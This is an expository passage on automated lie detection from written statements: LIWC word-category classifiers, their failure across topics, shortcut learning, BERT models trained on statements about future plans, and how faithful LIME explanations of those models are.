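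score = intercept + weight₁ × z₁ + weight₂ × z₂ + …

probability of truth = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Fitting the regression means finding the weights that make the known labels most probable. Newman and colleagues added categories one at a time, starting with the most significant, until no remaining category was significant at the 5% level. They tested the weights on each of the five experiments after fitting them on the other four.

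| Experiment left out for testing | Texts | Average length in words | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, filmed | 202 | 124 | 59% |
| Abortion, typed | 88 | 290 | 59% |
| Abortion, handwritten | 110 | 170 | 67% |
| Friends, filmed | 108 | 529 | 53% |
| Mock crime, filmed | 60 | 156 | 48% |

Each time the researchers tested the weights on an abortion experiment, the training data included the other two abortion experiments. Only the last two rows test the method on a new topic, and neither result is better than chance. The samples are small. With 60 texts, the mock crime result has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so it is weak evidence alone. But the two experiments have a combined accuracy of 51%, compared with 61% for the three on abortion, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points. Short texts can't explain the failure, since the descriptions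 of friends were by far the longest.

Newman and colleagues then took the five categories that had been significant in more than one of these equations and fitted a general equation to all 568 texts. Each term stands for a z score:

score = 0.260 × first-person singular + 0.250 × third-person pronouns − 0.217 × negative emotion + 0.419 × exclusive words − 0.259 × motion verbs

They coded truth as 1, so a positive weight means that a high rate of words in that category predicts honesty. The equation classified 61% of all the texts correctly and 67% of those on abortion. On the abortion texts, it misclassified 69 of 200 honest statements as lies, somewhat more than the human judges did, but it correctly identified 135 of the 200 lies, more than twice as many as the judges did.

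These percentages overstate the equation's accuracy, because they come from the same texts that determined the weights. If the equation was right on 61% of all 568 texts and 67% of the 400 on abortion, it was right on only about 80 of the other 168. That is no better than guessing, even though those texts had also helped to determine the weights.

The differences within each experiment explain why. Each cell in this table shows which group used the category more and by how much (Cohen's d).

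| Category | Abortion, filmed | Abortion, typed | Abortion, handwritten | Friends | Mock crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | truths 0.31 | truths 0.85 | truths 0.75 | lies 0.02 | lies 0.24 |
| Third-person pronouns | truths 0.22 | truths 0.30 | truths 0.07 | truths 0.24 | lies 0.21 |
| Negative emotion | lies 0.19 | lies 0.27 | lies 0.42 | truths 0.40 | lies 0.33 |
| Exclusive words | truths 0.40 | truths 1.23 | truths 0.91 | truths 0.02 | truths 0.30 |
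| Motion verbs | lies 0.14 | truths 0.09 | lies 0.31 | lies 0.40 | lies 0.29 |

Abortion is the topic of 70% of the texts, so it largely determines the weights. The third-person pronouns suggest that the topic still affected the results after the content categories were removed. Newman and colleagues expected liars to use more of these pronouns but found that they used fewer. Their explanation is that people who talk about abortion have to talk about women, and that liars may have mentioned particular people where honest speakers used a general "she". If that is right, the weight of 0.250 has little to do with how people deny a theft.

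Any two of Newman and colleagues' five test equations share three of their four training experiments, so the equations were bound to be similar. Newman and colleagues nevertheless cite the equations' close agreement, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, as evidence for a general profile.

Fornaciari and Poesio, in *Lexical vs. Surface Features in Deceptive Language Analysis*, tried the method on testimony from Italian criminal trials, using court judgments to decide which utterances were lies. With the Italian counterparts of the five categories, the classifier called 140 of 148 test utterances true and was right on 54.7%, the same score as calling them all true. With the counterparts of all 29 categories, it reached 73.7%. Fornaciari and Poesio suspect that single utterances are too short for five categories to describe them. The test utterances came from only four hearings, but the result suggests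 that the best predictors in one dataset may not be the best in another.

### An honest speaker who scores as a liar

A nurse gives a truthful account of a night shift: "Went in at nine. Walked up to the ward, ran into a horrible fight between two patients, went to fetch the doctor. Terrible night." She leaves out "I", as people often do when they are tired. She tells the events in order, without any "but" or "except". She uses negative words because the night was terrible, and verbs of motion because her job involves a lot of walking.

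Suppose her whole statement is one standard deviation below average in first-person singular pronouns and exclusive words, one above average in negative emotion words and motion verbs, and average in third-person pronouns. Newman and colleagues do not report an intercept, so this example uses zero, which is reasonable when the rates are standardized and there are as many lies as truths.

score = 0.260 × (−1) + 0.250 × 0 − 0.217 × 1 + 0.419 × (−1) − 0.259 × 1 = −1.155

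probability of truth = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.155) = 0.24

The equation gives a 76% probability that she is lying. If each of her four unusual rates were half as far from the average, the probability would still be 64% and the verdict would be the same. A liar with the opposite habits, who often says "I" and "but" and avoids unpleasant words, would be rated 76% likely to be honest.

The nurse's score is unusually low. If the five rates were independent, about 4% of statements would score this low. Even when the equation works as intended, a probability of 0.24 means that about one in four statements with this score should be honest, and the equation can't be used to identify which ones.

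### Learning the same patterns in other ways

A logistic regression gives each category one fixed weight, whereas a random forest, another common classifier, can treat the same rate differently depending on the others. It consists of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a random sample of the statements. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether articles make up more than 7% of the words, and each question is chosen from a random selection of categories. The forest then averages the trees' answers or takes a majority vote. Some trees might count a low rate of "I" as a sign of lying only when negative emotion is high, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. But the forest would still use only the nurse's word rates, and if most statements with similar rates in the training data were lies, most of the trees would classify hers as a lie.

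A language model can be trained on the raw text instead of LIWC percentages. It splits a statement into words and parts of words and represents each as a list of numbers learned earlier from large amounts of other text. Researchers then train it further on statements labelled truthful or deceptive, and each error changes the numbers slightly. If "my" is more common in the truthful statements, these changes make "my" count toward honesty. Words with similar uses have similar numbers, so the effect can spread to "mine" and "our". The model may therefore learn something close to LIWC's pronoun category without being given the word list.

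The Italian trials offer some evidence that classifiers don't need LIWC's categories. Fornaciari and Poesio also trained a classifier on only the most frequent words, parts of speech and short sequences of both. It was right on 69.6% of the test utterances, four percentage points below the best LIWC version, and it labeled 13 of the 81 true utterances false, compared with 5 for the LIWC version. Across the field, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 78.0% for models that use counted features such as LIWC's and 79.5% for those that use learned numerical representations of text. But similar accuracy does not prove that the models rely on the same patterns.

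A different task provides more direct evidence that language models pick up single-word patterns. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) tested models trained to judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. The models were given inputs of just one word, which is not enough to answer the question. On SNLI, a large dataset, words with a strong statistical link to an answer still raised the model's probability for that answer by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. On a second dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

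A model does not always use a pattern in its training data, however. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that contradiction is much more likely when "never" appears in a similar collection of sentence pairs (an odds ratio of 2.86), but that this does not show that a model uses the word. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspicious pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's probability fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same examples, depended on six. On movie-review sentiment, they found correlations in the data but no model that used them. Two lie classifiers trained on the same statements could also depend on different patterns, and a table of correlations would not show the difference.

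### Overlap errors and shortcut errors

Two kinds of error could lead a classifier to misjudge the nurse. In an overlap error, the cue is real, but some honest people use the category as liars typically do. Suppose researchers had ideal data and five independent cues that held everywhere, with a combined distance of 0.58. The classifier would still label 39% of honest statements as lies. More data of the same kind would not help, and moving the cutoff would only exchange false positives for false negatives.

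A classifier makes a shortcut error when it relies on a pattern that is an accident of how the dataset was collected. Suppose a research team collected its honest statements in December and its lies in June. A classifier could learn that "Christmas" indicates honesty and do very well on the team's own data, but then label true accounts of summer holidays as lies.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) is about software that chooses among algorithms, but its distinction between core and spurious input features also applies to lie detection. A spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core features provide during training, and adds none after deployment. "Christmas" fits this definition well.

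In Hauch's data, the correlation between "I" and lying reversed between neutral and negative events. A classifier trained on one kind of event and used on the other would therefore treat "I" as evidence for the wrong verdict, which is worse than if the correlation had disappeared. If a category differs by 0.26 standard deviations between lies and truths, a classifier using it alone is 55% accurate when the difference keeps its direction, 50% when it disappears and 45% when it reverses.

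A single wrong verdict is seldom enough to tell which kind of error occurred. The nurse's "horrible" and "terrible" contributed to an overlap error if guilt makes liars use more negative words, but to a shortcut error if the classifier's weight on negative words mainly reflects how students argue about abortion. Telling the two apart requires testing the classifier on different data, where overlap errors continue at about the same rate and shortcut errors become more frequent.

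### How the idea of a shortcut developed

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". In its simplest example, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. In another example, a medical system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal marker on the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

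In both cases the usual test could not reveal the problem, because researchers normally test on a random part of their dataset, which contains the same shortcuts as the rest. Newman and colleagues avoided this in 2003 by testing on a separate experiment. Later work on lying has often been less strict. Loconte and colleagues found that only 24% of models had been tested on independent data, and they estimate that accuracy is about five points lower in such tests than within a single dataset.

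The definition by Geirhos and colleagues depends on an intended solution, such as classifying stars by their shape, and they concede that people have to decide what that solution is. Nobody can point to an equivalent of shape for lying. *Competency Problems* avoids this difficulty with a much stricter standard. Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the answer, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. For example, "amazing" is common in favorable movie reviews, but a competent reader looks at the sentence around it.

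This standard seems too strict. It would make every LIWC cue to lying a shortcut, because even a reader who understands a statement perfectly doesn't know whether its author believes it. According to theories of lying, word rates change because of what liars feel or remember. Such a change would be real evidence, even though measuring it requires no understanding of the statement. A better test is whether the difference persists across topics and people. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no standard definition of a shortcut, and proposes one.

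Gardner and colleagues are more persuasive on how shortcuts get into data. In their model, a person creating examples rejects some of those that combine a certain word with a certain label. If the rejection rate is r (here a probability, not a correlation), and the word would otherwise be equally common under both labels, then

share of the word's appearances that have the other label = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

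If people asked to invent a weekend plan discard one in ten of the ideas that involve work because something more fun comes to mind, 1 ÷ 1.9, or 52.6%, of the finished statements that mention work will be honest. Collecting more statements in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes it look more certain. After about 1,000 statements that mention work, the difference from 50% would typically pass an ordinary significance test.

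### Why training favors shortcuts

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains why an ordinary classifier relies on a shortcut when better features are available. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors. Once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers for most examples, few errors remain to make the model learn other features, and it tends to memorize the exceptions instead.

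Their alternative is to train a model to predict the whole text for each label, then choose the label under which the text is more probable. The model must learn every feature of the text. On the only text dataset in their comparison, a collection of online comments, this method raised accuracy for the group it classified least accurately from 53.3% to 61.4%, but lowered overall accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%.

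Two papers add to this account, both for simplified settings or images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that early in training, a simplified network learns a spurious feature faster than a core one if the spurious feature is common and stronger. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how readily a network picks up a shortcut and finds that this increases with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

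Neither paper studied lies, but their results point to a problem for lie classifiers, because the genuine cues are so weak. A topic word that appears in 60% of the lies and 40% of the honest statements gives 60% accuracy by itself, compared with 55% for a typical LIWC category. Even a fairly weak shortcut can therefore outweigh any effect that lying has on a person's wording.

One way to counter this is invariant risk minimization, which trains a model on several datasets at once and penalizes relationships that differ between them. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found that this method kept models from relying on shortcuts planted in text, even when some labels were wrong. Applied to Newman's five experiments, it would presumably reduce the weight of "I", which pointed toward honesty in the abortion experiments and toward lying in the mock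 crime. Grunenwald and colleagues also found that the penalty needs careful adjustment when the words that form a shortcut also carry meaning. Negative emotion words probably pose this problem, since they can reflect a liar's guilt as well as an unpleasant topic.

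## Misclassified statements in a study of future plans

Studies of lie detection usually report how often a classifier was wrong, but not what the misjudged people wrote. An exception is a 2022 study by Ilias and colleagues, who trained several models on short statements about people's plans for the coming week and calculated which LIWC categories correlated with lying in them. They then examined the words that led a model to four of its verdicts, two of which were wrong. They concluded that the model misjudges honest people who use the categories typical of liars, and liars who use the categories typical of honest people.

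### Lying about somebody else's plan

The statements come from *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020). The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and asked for their most significant non-work activity in the next seven days. The activity had to be specific, with a clear start and end, such as a brother's wedding. The researchers then asked participants to answer two questions in writing, describing the activity in as much detail as possible and saying what they could to reassure the reader that it was true. Participants knew that human experts and an automated system would assess their answers.

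Honest participants wrote about their own activity. Each liar saw three activities that honest participants had entered and marked the ones that did not apply to the liar. The researchers picked one of the marked activities at random, and the liar had to present it as their own most important plan. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* calls this a false intention, a future action that someone claims to plan but does not intend to carry out.

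Liars who choose their own topic can describe something they did last month and move it to next Saturday. To prevent this, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) assigned activities to liars in an earlier study of weekend plans, *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*. The lies reuse honest people's activities, which keeps the topics similar but not identical. Suppose 20% of participants are planning a meal out. None of them can be assigned a meal out as a false plan, so only about 16% of the lies will be about one. Eating words would then be slightly more common in the honest statements even if both groups described meals in the same way.

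Of 2,027 participants, Kleinberg and Verschuere excluded 345 for missing or too-short answers, 29 who could not correctly state their instructions, and 13 whose two answers were too similar. That left 1,640 statements, 857 deceptive and 783 truthful. The median first answer was 46 words long, the same length as the plan scored by hand earlier. On average, participants rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.45 out of 10. Nobody checked whether the honest participants later did what they had described.

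### Twenty-six small correlations

Ilias and colleagues ran the 2015 version of LIWC on the statements and correlated each category with the label. Twenty-six correlations remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, so about one of them may be due to chance. The table lists ten of the 26 but doesn't show whether they are positive or negative.

| Category | Examples | More common in | Correlation |
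|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophes | ' | lies | 0.19 |
| Eating and drinking | dish, eat, pizza | truths | 0.17 |
| Past focus | ago, did, talked | lies | 0.12 |
| Leisure | cook, chat, movie | truths | 0.12 |
| Future focus | may, will, soon | truths | 0.12 |
| Reward | take, prize, benefit | lies | 0.11 |
| All pronouns | I, them, itself | lies | 0.10 |
| Articles | a, an, the | truths | 0.09 |
| Exclamation marks | ! | lies | 0.09 |
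| Positive emotion | love, nice, sweet | lies | 0.08 |

The two groups are close enough in size to use the conversion for balanced data. For apostrophes, the strongest cue of all,

d = 2 × 0.185 ÷ √(1 − 0.185²) = 0.38

accuracy = Φ(0.38 ÷ 2) = 57.5%

For exclamation marks, d is 0.18, and a rule using only them would be 53.6% accurate. Out of 100 lies and 100 honest statements, it would label about 107 correctly, compared with about 115 for a rule using only apostrophes and 100 for guessing.

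The correlations are a poor fit for the theories of lying. First-person singular pronouns and negative emotion words, the main categories in the distancing and guilt accounts, are not among the 26. Liars also wrote more, averaging 52 words in the first answer compared with 46 for honest participants, although the cognitive load account predicts shorter lies. Hauch had found the same exception for lies told through a computer. In Hauch's pooled data, future and leisure words were slightly more common in lies, but here they were less common in lies.

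The difference in length affects the other categories too, because LIWC reports percentages. If an honest writer and a liar each use two leisure words, the rate is 4.3% in the honest writer's 46 words and 3.8% in the liar's 52. Leisure words can therefore be a sign of honesty only because liars added sentences about something else. The apostrophe count is also hard to interpret because it combines possessives such as "David's" with contractions such as "I've" and "she's", which contain pronouns and verbs that LIWC counts in other categories.

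Ilias and colleagues also found that 35% of the distinct words in the first answers appeared in both truthful and deceptive statements. They take this as a sign that liars and truth-tellers use different words, but that doesn't follow, because many words in any collection of texts occur only once and so cannot appear in both groups. Interpreting the figure requires comparing it with the overlap between two random halves of the same statements, which they do not report.

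### Why a lie about next week might be in the past tense

Past focus is an odd sign of lying in a study where everyone wrote about the future. The two statements that Ilias and colleagues print to illustrate their correlations suggest a reason. In the honest one, the writer will go to a party at a friend's home, expects burgers and salads, and will sit in the shade. Three of its 38 words are "will" and three are personal pronouns. The lie is about a motorcycle holiday, but the first 38 of its 57 words explain how the writer got a license, how a friend had got one earlier, and how the two lost touch after university. The whole statement contains 13 personal pronouns and no "will".

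One hypothesis is that liars wrote backstories because the plan was not theirs. Someone who is going to a party on Saturday can just describe the party, but someone who has just received a stranger's plan for a motorcycle holiday may feel a need to explain how it came about. That explanation will be in the past tense and involve other people, which would explain why the lies were longer and had higher rates of past focus and pronouns.

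Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, analyzed the same statements with LIWC-22 and found that the false plans referred more to the past and present and contained more words about thinking, more mentions of people and more references to the writer. They connect this with earlier findings that honest people describe how they will do something while liars explain why. *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* asked participants to mark the false parts of their own statements and found that these parts came largely from past personal experience. Liars evidently draw on the past for material, though that study did not assign them a stranger's plan.

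Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis in their weekend study. Two coders rated 74 statements about the coming weekend on scales from 1 to 7. Honest plans scored higher than lies on how the writer would carry out the activity (4.6 compared with 4.0), but the scores for explaining why were nearly identical (3.24 for honest plans, 3.25 for lies). The scale covered reasons of every kind, including ones about the future, and a sample this small could miss a modest difference. Still, these ratings are the only direct measurement of explanations here.

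Readers could settle the question by marking every sentence about events before the plan and recalculating the correlations without those sentences. If past focus and pronouns then no longer differed between truthful and deceptive statements, they would be signs of having to defend a plan that someone else chose. A traveler with a real ticket who lies only about the purpose of the trip has much less to make up and might write no backstory.

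### What the models gained over counting

Kleinberg and Verschuere had already trained a random forest on all 93 LIWC categories, using 1,313 statements. It correctly classified 68.5% of the other 327 (95% confidence interval 63 to 74%). Ilias and colleagues built six models on the language model BERT. In their best model, two copies of BERT with identical weights process the two answers. The model then compares every word of one answer with every word of the other and sets how much each word counts. The final layers turn the result into a probability that the statement is a lie.

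They tested the models by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the statements into five parts and using each part to test a model trained on the other four. They repeated this five times and averaged the 25 results.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Lies recognized | Honest statements recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | parts of speech | 63.6% | 70.8% | 55.8% |
| Random forest | 93 LIWC categories | 68.5% | 76.0% | 60.3% |
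| Simplest BERT model | first answer | 66.4% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Best BERT model with one answer | first answer | 69.3% | 72.7% | 65.7% |
| Best BERT model | both answers | 70.6% | 77.7% | 62.9% |
| The same with LIWC added | both answers, 93 LIWC categories | 70.2% | 76.7% | 63.0% |

BERT beat the LIWC forest by 2.1 percentage points. With only 327 test statements, the forest's result has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Ilias and colleagues also tested their models on a collection of statements from 512 people, who each wrote seven truths and seven lies on topics of their choice. The best BERT model reached 68.4% there, slightly below the 69.5% of an older classifier that used only parts of speech.

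Adding the LIWC percentages to BERT did not help. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points, much less than it varied between test rounds, and RoBERTa's accuracy likewise fell from 69.7% to 69.3%. BERT may already have learned the information that LIWC provides, since the two do almost equally well alone, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Ilias and colleagues attribute the slight drop to the way they joined the two inputs, which was to place the LIWC figures next to BERT's own numbers shortly before the final layers. For this model alone, they also switched to a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The model received LIWC figures for the first answer only, and had about 1,050 statements per round from which to learn how to use the 93 extra numbers.

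The result is evidence that adding LIWC to a model of this kind does not improve accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether the model relies on pronouns or future words. A more informative test would be to predict each LIWC percentage from BERT's internal numbers, or to check whether BERT and the forest misjudge the same people.

The best model recognized 62.9% of the honest statements. In one complete pass through the data, it labeled about 291 of the 783 honest statements as lies and accepted about 191 of the 857 lies as true. People who read the plans tended to make the opposite error, believing most of the liars. When they could overrule the LIWC classifier, accuracy fell to chance.

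The 37% figure is also an average over test rounds with very different results. The share of honest statements recognized has a standard deviation of 10.3 points across rounds. The model's ranking of statements is more stable. Given a random lie and a random honest statement, it rates the lie as more likely to be deceptive 78% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 2.9 points. The trained copies rank statements about equally well but differ in how many they call lies, so one copy could call an honest statement near the cutoff honest and another could call it a lie.

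Accuracy is probably lower on new participants. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a LIWC classifier on statements about weekend plans. It correctly classified 81% of a test set of 31 statements from the same experiment, but 61% of the 385 statements from their next experiment.

Later models have improved on the 2022 results only slightly. In 2023 Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained FLAN-T5, a more general language model from Google, on the same plans and reached 71.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 72.3% when they added opinions and memories to the training data, but a model trained only on opinions and memories classified about 55% of the plans correctly. A logistic regression on counts of individual words reached 67.1%.

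Chatbot-style models that receive an instruction instead of training on labelled statements have done worse. On a different dataset in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a trained BERT reached 70%, while four such models scored between 52 and 60%. These four classified nearly all statements as honest. GPT-4o-mini, for example, recognized 99% of the honest statements and 7% of the lies. In the 2026 synthesis by Loconte and colleagues, trained models of BERT's type were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simpler statistical models, and large language models, used mostly by instruction, were 1.2 points less accurate. The synthesis does not cover the strongest current models because its literature search ended in March 2025.

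### How LIME assigns a verdict to words

BERT outputs a probability without any reasons. To see which words mattered, Ilias and colleagues used LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It explains one statement at a time:

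1. List the different words in the statement and treat each as present or absent.
2. Make many copies with random words deleted. Some copies lose one word and others lose nearly all of them. Ilias and colleagues used 5,000.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability that it is a lie.
4. Give copies that resemble the original more influence. A copy at distance D from the original counts with a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the influence falls.
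5. Give each word a score, so that adding up the scores of the words left in a copy comes as close as possible to the classifier's probability for that copy. Only a limited number of words receive a score, to keep the explanation readable.

Formally, the last step looks for the scores that minimize

sum over all copies of: weight × (classifier's probability − sum of the scores of the remaining words)²

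The sum usually also includes a constant. Words with positive scores push the verdict toward "deceptive", and those with negative scores toward "truthful".

Suppose a classifier gives a statement a 70% probability of being a lie. Without "promised" the probability is 62%, without "will" it is 75%, and without either it is 67%. Scores of +8 points for "promised" and −5 for "will" reproduce all four results. Now suppose the probability without either word is 55%. Deleting "will" then raises the probability if "promised" is still there but lowers it if "promised" is gone, which no pair of fixed scores can reproduce. If all four versions count equally, the best compromise is +14 for "promised" and +1 for "will". "Will" then appears to be very weak evidence of lying, although removing it from the full statement raises the probability of a lie from 70% to 75%. The weighting in step 4 reduces this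 problem but does not remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful explanation of this form may exist if the classifier combines words in complicated ways even for texts close to the original. They suggest reporting how well the scores fit.

LIME can be very good at exposing shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. According to LIME, one prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Headers clearly have nothing to do with religious belief, so this shortcut is easy to recognize. Researchers can't check a lie detector the same way, because nobody knows in advance whether "will" should be related to honesty.

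LIME also scores individual words rather than categories, so a negative score for "will" doesn't show that the model treats "may" or "soon" the same way. Ilias and colleagues linked the scored words to categories themselves, by looking them up in their list of correlations.

### Four verdicts, two of them wrong

Ilias and colleagues applied LIME to their best model and showed one example of each possible outcome. The table lists the words they single out.

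| True label | Verdict | Pushed toward "truthful" | Pushed toward "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | leisure centre, walk, swimming, words about home | personal pronouns |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | will | personal pronouns, promised, gotten, She's, can't, excited |
| Truthful | Deceptive | will, the, food | personal pronouns, congratulate, accomplishment, graduated, purchased, an exclamation mark |
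| Deceptive | Truthful | will, may, a, cinema, entertainment | personal pronouns, but few of them |

The truthful statement that the model classified as deceptive was apparently about a plan to celebrate someone's graduation. Such a plan is hard to describe without the words that led to this error. The writer used the past tense because the graduation and the purchase had already happened. "Congratulate" and "accomplishment" are on LIWC's list of reward words, but people also use them to talk about graduations. Pronouns are likely when the celebration is for another person, and an exclamation mark suits a happy occasion. Most of these words would have been absent if the same writer had been planning to go swimming.

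This statement also includes a true backstory, because the celebration had a reason. If the liars in this dataset wrote about the past because they had to explain a stranger's plan, the model learned to associate background information with lying, and the past-tense words here contributed to a shortcut error. If liars explain themselves more in any setting, the same words contributed to an overlap error.

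The lie that the model classified as truthful was about an outing to the cinema. It contained "will" and "may", some articles, two leisure words and few pronouns. Ilias and colleagues attribute the error to this resemblance to honest statements, which is reasonable, but the experiment helped to create the resemblance. The liar was describing an activity that came from an honest participant, and could hardly write about a trip to the cinema without leisure words, whereas a liar who had to describe a motorcycle holiday had a harder task.

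### How much four examples can support

Ilias and colleagues' explanation for the errors is plausible, but they show only two errors out of roughly 480 in each pass through the data. They do not report how they chose them, so readers cannot tell whether the four cases in the table were picked because they fit the correlations. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had already proposed a procedure for selecting a small set of cases that together cover the words most important to the model.

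Another difficulty is that all four statements, including the two that the model judged correctly, contain words from both lists. Ilias and colleagues attribute the error about the graduation plan to the "majority of tokens" belonging to categories that go with lying. They use the same phrase about the honest party statement, where the words they list make up 10 of 38. They needed a count to support this claim, and it would have been easy to make because LIWC had already scored every statement. They could have compared the rates of pronouns, past focus and future focus in the honest statements that the model misjudged with those in the honest statements it recognized.

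Loconte, Russo and colleagues came closer to this a year later. They trained FLAN-T5 on plans, opinions and memories together and measured 26 features of style, including several based on LIWC, in every test statement. Correctly classified truths and lies differed in several features, mainly the length and complexity of the text. But in eight of ten test rounds, truths that the model labeled as lies did not differ significantly in any feature from correctly classified lies. In nine of ten, lies that it labeled as truths did not differ significantly from correctly classified truths. We would expect this if the model misclassifies people when they write like the other group.

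It is still indirect support for the account of the future plans. Plans made up only 17% of the 9,646 statements. Each round contained about 200 errors, and after the correction for testing 26 features, only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation would have been significant. Nearly all the differences between lies and truths that Ilias and colleagues found are smaller than that. This study also lacks the most important comparison, between misjudged and correctly judged honest statements.

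Even a complete count would show only that certain words and certain errors occur together. A graduation plan differs from a swimming plan in many ways besides its verbs and pronouns, and any of these differences may have affected the model's output. LIME changes the text, but only by deleting words, which leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. Ilias and colleagues warn that LIME's simple model may reach its results differently from the classifier it approximates. They did not test whether the classification would change if the graduation plan were rewritten with fewer pronouns and past-tense verbs but the same meaning.

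## Do the words cause the verdict?

LIME highlighted the pronouns and past-tense verbs in the honest graduation plan, but something else about the plan may have led BERT to classify it as a lie. One way to check is to test how reliable LIME is. Another is to change the words and see whether the classifier's verdict changes.

### Whether LIME finds words known to matter

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model works. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) notes that the two do not always coincide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will treat similar inputs, as a faithful one should. If pronouns pushed the model toward labeling the graduation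 plan "deceptive", the model should give a version with fewer pronouns a lower probability of being a lie.

The explanation is plausible because pronouns fit a theory of lying, but that is little evidence that it is faithful to how the classifier reached its verdict. *ICE* (2026) compared plausibility and faithfulness in three language models that judged pairs of sentences. How well the explanations matched human ones never correlated more strongly than 0.04 with how faithful they were.

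To measure faithfulness directly, researchers need to know already which words a model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and made those words determine the label. BERT models trained on the altered data classified new texts containing the planted words almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted words, so a good explanation method should rank those words at the top.

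In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, two words determined it only if both were present, and in the third, only if they appeared in a certain order. The table shows how many of LIME's top-ranked words were planted when it used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Planted shortcut | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 98% | 99% | 100% |
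| Two words, both present | 88% | 77% | 59% |
| Two words, in order | 77% | 71% | 78% |

The short reviews average 20 words, so a random guess would find a single planted word about 5% of the time. LIME is very good at this task. It does worse with pairs, where its score of 59% is roughly what it would get if it usually found one of the two words and missed the other. The score also depends on the settings. With 100 copies instead of 3,000, LIME scored 67% for one word in the Wikipedia comments. It also did better on average when Bastings and colleagues replaced words with a marker for unknown words than when they deleted them.

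Explanation methods can also give contradictory results. For one film review that BERT had classified, a method based on the model's sensitivity to each word gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, and LIME gave it the lowest. With BERT, the sensitivity method found 87% to 100% of the planted words, but with an older type of network it often found only about half.

Lies are a harder case than any of these because a planted word determined the label every time, whereas the strongest category in the future plans had a correlation of only 0.19 with lying. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied weaker shortcuts by training GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names were in just 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "wrong" actor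 into a test review lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When each name appeared in about 25 of nearly 25,000 reviews, and a fifth of those had the opposite label, accuracy still fell by 4 points. A rare noun in the graduation plan could have influenced BERT in the same way, even if it belonged to none of the categories that correlate with lying.

LIME separated the planted names from random names about as well as a new method that traces the model's internal computations. But LIME gave the two sets of names closer scores, so Eshuijs and colleagues consider the new method better when the right cutoff is unknown. People looking for shortcuts in a lie detector don't know the right cutoff either, because nobody has marked the shortcuts in advance.

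In an older experiment with images, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts (marks and blurred backgrounds) in training images, then had 200 people use explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable. Participants who did not know about the shortcut could not detect it with any of three kinds of explanation. Among those who did know, only those given concept-based explanations benefited, and only when the shortcut was visible. The experiment did not test LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may work for unknown shortcuts.

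They also found false alarms, in which an explanation highlighted a planted mark that the model had not relied on. This is a problem for the account of the future plans. All four examples contained words from both sides of the list of correlations, so Ilias and colleagues would probably have found an explanation for any verdict.

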